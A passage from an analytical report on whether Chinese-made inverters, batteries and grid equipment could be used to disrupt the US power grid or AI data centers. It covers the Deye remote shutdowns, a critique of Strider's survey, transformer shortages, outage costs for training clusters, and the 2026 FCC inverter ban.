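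The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*). A little more evidence appeared that August, when the Federal Highway Administration circulated a note about solar-powered roadside equipment. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) reports that the note described undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. At least one federal agency therefore took the discoveries seriously enough to warn its staff. But pv magazine pointed out that the note did not make clear which equipment was suspect, and the agency may have been repeating the discoveries Reuters had reported.

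Some products probably did contain unlisted radios, but it is unknown whether anyone put them there for sabotage. The owner's remedy is much the same either way, since an engineer can open a sample of the equipment and look for radios.

### The Deye shutdowns

There is better evidence that a maker's software can stop inverters remotely. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. According to EG4 Electronics (2024), an American inverter company, the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a dispute over who could sell Deye's products there. Sol-Ark, an American brand for which Deye also makes inverters, said it had no control over what Deye did. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working.

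Deye disputed this account, telling heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown a pop-up message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled them. Both sides could be partly right. If the firmware automatically checked an inverter's location and stopped it from running outside its permitted market, owners would have lost their power without anyone at Deye sending a command to each machine.

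The inverters were disabled through a function they already had, apparently for commercial reasons. The case doesn't show that Beijing ordered anything or that a large plant behind a firewall would have stopped. Nobody has published a reliable count of the inverters affected. Still, customers lost the use of equipment they had paid for, and nobody has shown this happening with Nvidia's chips or Innolight's transceivers.

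No one has documented a deliberate attack of this kind on a power grid. DW reports no known case of Chinese inverters shutting down part of a European grid, and Culler and colleagues say researchers have tested most of the feared attacks only in laboratories.

### The Strider survey

The most quoted figures on Chinese equipment in the American grid come from Strider Technologies' *In Broad Daylight* (2025). Strider surveyed utilities and energy companies representing about 12% of US generating capacity, and 86% of them used at least one Chinese supplier that it calls "risky". Strider calls a supplier risky if it found a direct link between the supplier and an organization such as the Chinese military or a sanctioned company.

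Strider doesn't say how many companies it surveyed, but its percentages give a clue.

| Supplier | Share of surveyed companies | Count if there were seven |
|---|---|---|
| Any "risky" supplier | 86% | 6 |
| Sungrow | 71% | 5 |
| Huawei | 43% | 3 |
| JinkoSolar | 29% | 2 |
| CATL | 14% | 1 |

All five percentages are multiples of one-seventh. A sample of 14 would give the same percentages only if every count were even, so seven seems the most likely sample size. Seven large utilities could well own 12% of the country's capacity, but they would poorly represent the thousands of others.

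The survey also counts a company with a few old Sungrow inverters the same as one that depends on them. This may explain why an Arizona regulator, Nick Myers, reached a different conclusion. The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* (2025) reports that he investigated the state's utilities and called the issue a "nothingburger" because they used few or none of these inverters. Huawei's 43% probably reflects old equipment too, since the company left the American inverter market in 2019.

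Strider's other numbers need similar care. It links nearly half of 64,566 inverter and battery shipment records to risky manufacturers, but the company with the most records, 3,829, is EcoFlow, which is best known for portable batteries. Sungrow has only 358, though a single Sungrow shipment might supply a whole power plant. Strider also sells intelligence on risky suppliers, so it gains business when customers worry about them.

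Its firmest finding is a list of 66 solar sites in 22 states, 51 of which use Sungrow equipment. The 66 sites have a combined capacity of at least 5,400 megawatts, or about 0.4% of the roughly 1,300 gigawatts of US generating capacity. Strider says the true number of such sites is certainly much higher.

### Imports and delayed data centers

China supplies a large share of the equipment that American data centers are waiting for. Culler and colleagues put its share of US battery storage imports at 70% in 2024. *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a 2026 Bloomberg report, puts its share of battery imports at over 40%. The second figure probably covers more kinds of battery, which would explain the difference. China's share is close to 30% in some categories of transformers and switchgear.

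US imports of high-power transformers from China grew from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. Canada, Mexico and South Korea supply more of them, but demand has outgrown total manufacturing capacity. Before 2020, American buyers waited 24 to 30 months for a high-power transformer, and the wait can now be five years. Developers usually want to finish an AI data center in under 18 months.

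Tom's Hardware reports that close to half of the data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Developers expected to open about 12 gigawatts of capacity that year, but only a third of it was under construction. These figures were projections made partway through the year, although the headline implies the delays had already happened. Shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries were one major cause, but the figures don't show how many projects would have been on time without these shortages.

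Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one missing transformer can delay the whole site. Beijing could therefore slow American AI development by restricting exports, without tampering with installed equipment. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, told The Washington Post that he would expect Beijing to cut off exports in a conflict over Taiwan. He had seen no evidence of Chinese plans to hack inverters at American plants. American factories are expanding slowly. Siemens Energy's new plant in North Carolina is due to make 57 large transformers a year by 2027.

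### A fault on the data center's own site

Suppose an AI company in Texas has a cluster of 16,000 accelerators and a Chinese battery system beside the building. If the battery system switches off, the cluster normally keeps running on power from the grid. But thousands of accelerators pause and restart together during training, and some sites use batteries to smooth the jumps in demand, so the company might have to slow the training job down.

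A fault in the UPS is more serious because the servers' power passes through it. Data centers install spare units, and a failed unit can usually connect the servers directly to the incoming supply. Spares work well against ordinary breakdowns, which rarely happen in several units at once, but are less useful if every unit runs the same faulty firmware. However, the main UPS suppliers to American data centers are Western companies such as Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Eaton, so Chinese firms more often supply the battery cells than the controls.

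If the servers did lose power, the training job would stop at once. Everything since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, would be lost. With a checkpoint every hour, the average loss is half an hour of work. If the restart takes three hours and an accelerator costs $2 an hour, which is a rough guess, the outage costs

16,000 accelerators × 3.5 hours × $2 = $112,000

That is a small sum for a company with a cluster of this size. Large training jobs already recover from frequent interruptions, such as the GPU faults that stopped Meta's Llama 3 training about every six hours. Some servers might not restart after a sudden power loss, but engineers could replace them from stock.

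Physical damage would cost far more. By the same calculation, a battery fire that closed the site for two weeks would cost about $10.8 million, and it would delay the company's next model by two weeks. Researchers have found that harmful settings can overheat batteries, though independent safety devices should normally disconnect them first. A checkpoint doesn't help users who are waiting for a reply, so the owner of a service that answers users needs spare capacity at another site.

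### A fault on the wider grid

Switching off many inverters at once could cause a blackout if the grid lost more power than its reserves could replace. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. Strider's 66 sites have more capacity than that, but they are spread over 22 states, and the mainland United States has three largely separate grids. Each grid keeps reserves for the sudden loss of its largest plants, usually a few gigawatts. Switching off all 66 sites would therefore have almost no effect at night, and even during the day it might not cause a blackout unless most of them were on one grid or the attacker chose a day when power was already short.

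In a blackout, a data center with working generators could run for a day or two on stored fuel, and longer with deliveries. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power within moments. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, and grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

In a blackout, a company without enough generators could save its model and wait for power to return. The blackout would harm homes and hospitals much more than a training run, so it would be a clumsy way to sabotage an AI project, and the US government would probably treat it as an attack on the whole country.

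### The inverter ban and the tax rules

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List, which bars new models from sale. It quoted a finding by national security agencies that weaknesses in the devices' remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". In *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law firm Wiley expected the FCC's broad first definition to affect battery backup in everything from homes to data centers.

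Three weeks later the FCC (2026) limited the ban to inverters designed to work alongside the grid and sometimes send power into it. The new definition covers both wired and wireless connections, and it includes inverters that can accept a communication device as well as those that already contain one. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez said American companies found the rollout of such changes "haphazard and chaotic", according to *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026).

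The Pentagon had recommended the change because an inverter that can't connect to the grid poses a risk "limited to local impacts". This is sensible if the aim is to prevent blackouts, but data center owners have most reason to fear a local failure. The ban apparently wouldn't cover a foreign-made UPS that supplies only its own building, though it would cover a battery system that sells power back to the grid.

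Like the FCC's bans on drones and routers, this one exempts already approved models, and their makers may keep updating them until at least January 2029, according to Cooley (2026), another law firm. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the approvals don't expire. So a data center could buy an approved Sungrow model in 2027 and connect it to Sungrow's servers.

Tax rules put more immediate pressure on buyers. Under a 2025 law, a storage project that starts construction in 2026 must get at least 55% of its equipment, by cost, from suppliers without prohibited ties to China or a few other countries. Otherwise it loses a federal tax credit. Culler and colleagues give the formula:

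qualifying share = (total cost − cost from prohibited suppliers) ÷ total cost

A project might have $100 million of equipment, including $50 million of cells and $2 million of controls. If only the cells come from a prohibited Chinese supplier, other suppliers account for 50% of the cost and the project fails the cost test. If only the controls do, that share is 98% and the project passes, even though the controls are what give the maker reach into the project. The law has other tests, including one for contracts that give a prohibited company effective control, but the cost formula mainly reduces dependence on Chinese supplies.

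Congress has also barred the Pentagon from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, and a bill introduced in 2025 would extend a similar ban to the Department of Homeland Security. In late 2025, 52 Republican lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to restrict imports of Chinese inverters. They linked the danger from inverters to the extra demand AI data centers put on the grid (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). China's commerce ministry called the FCC's July decision discriminatory and threatened "resolute countermeasures" (Xinhua, *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products*, 2026).

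Removing the inverters already in use would be much harder than stopping new models. Patrick Miller, a cybersecurity specialist, told The Washington Post that the United States couldn't buy enough inverters elsewhere and would run short of power if it tried to replace the Chinese ones. Miller wants American officials to inspect and certify Chinese inverters instead. An inspector could find an unlisted radio, but would have to check the firmware again after every update.
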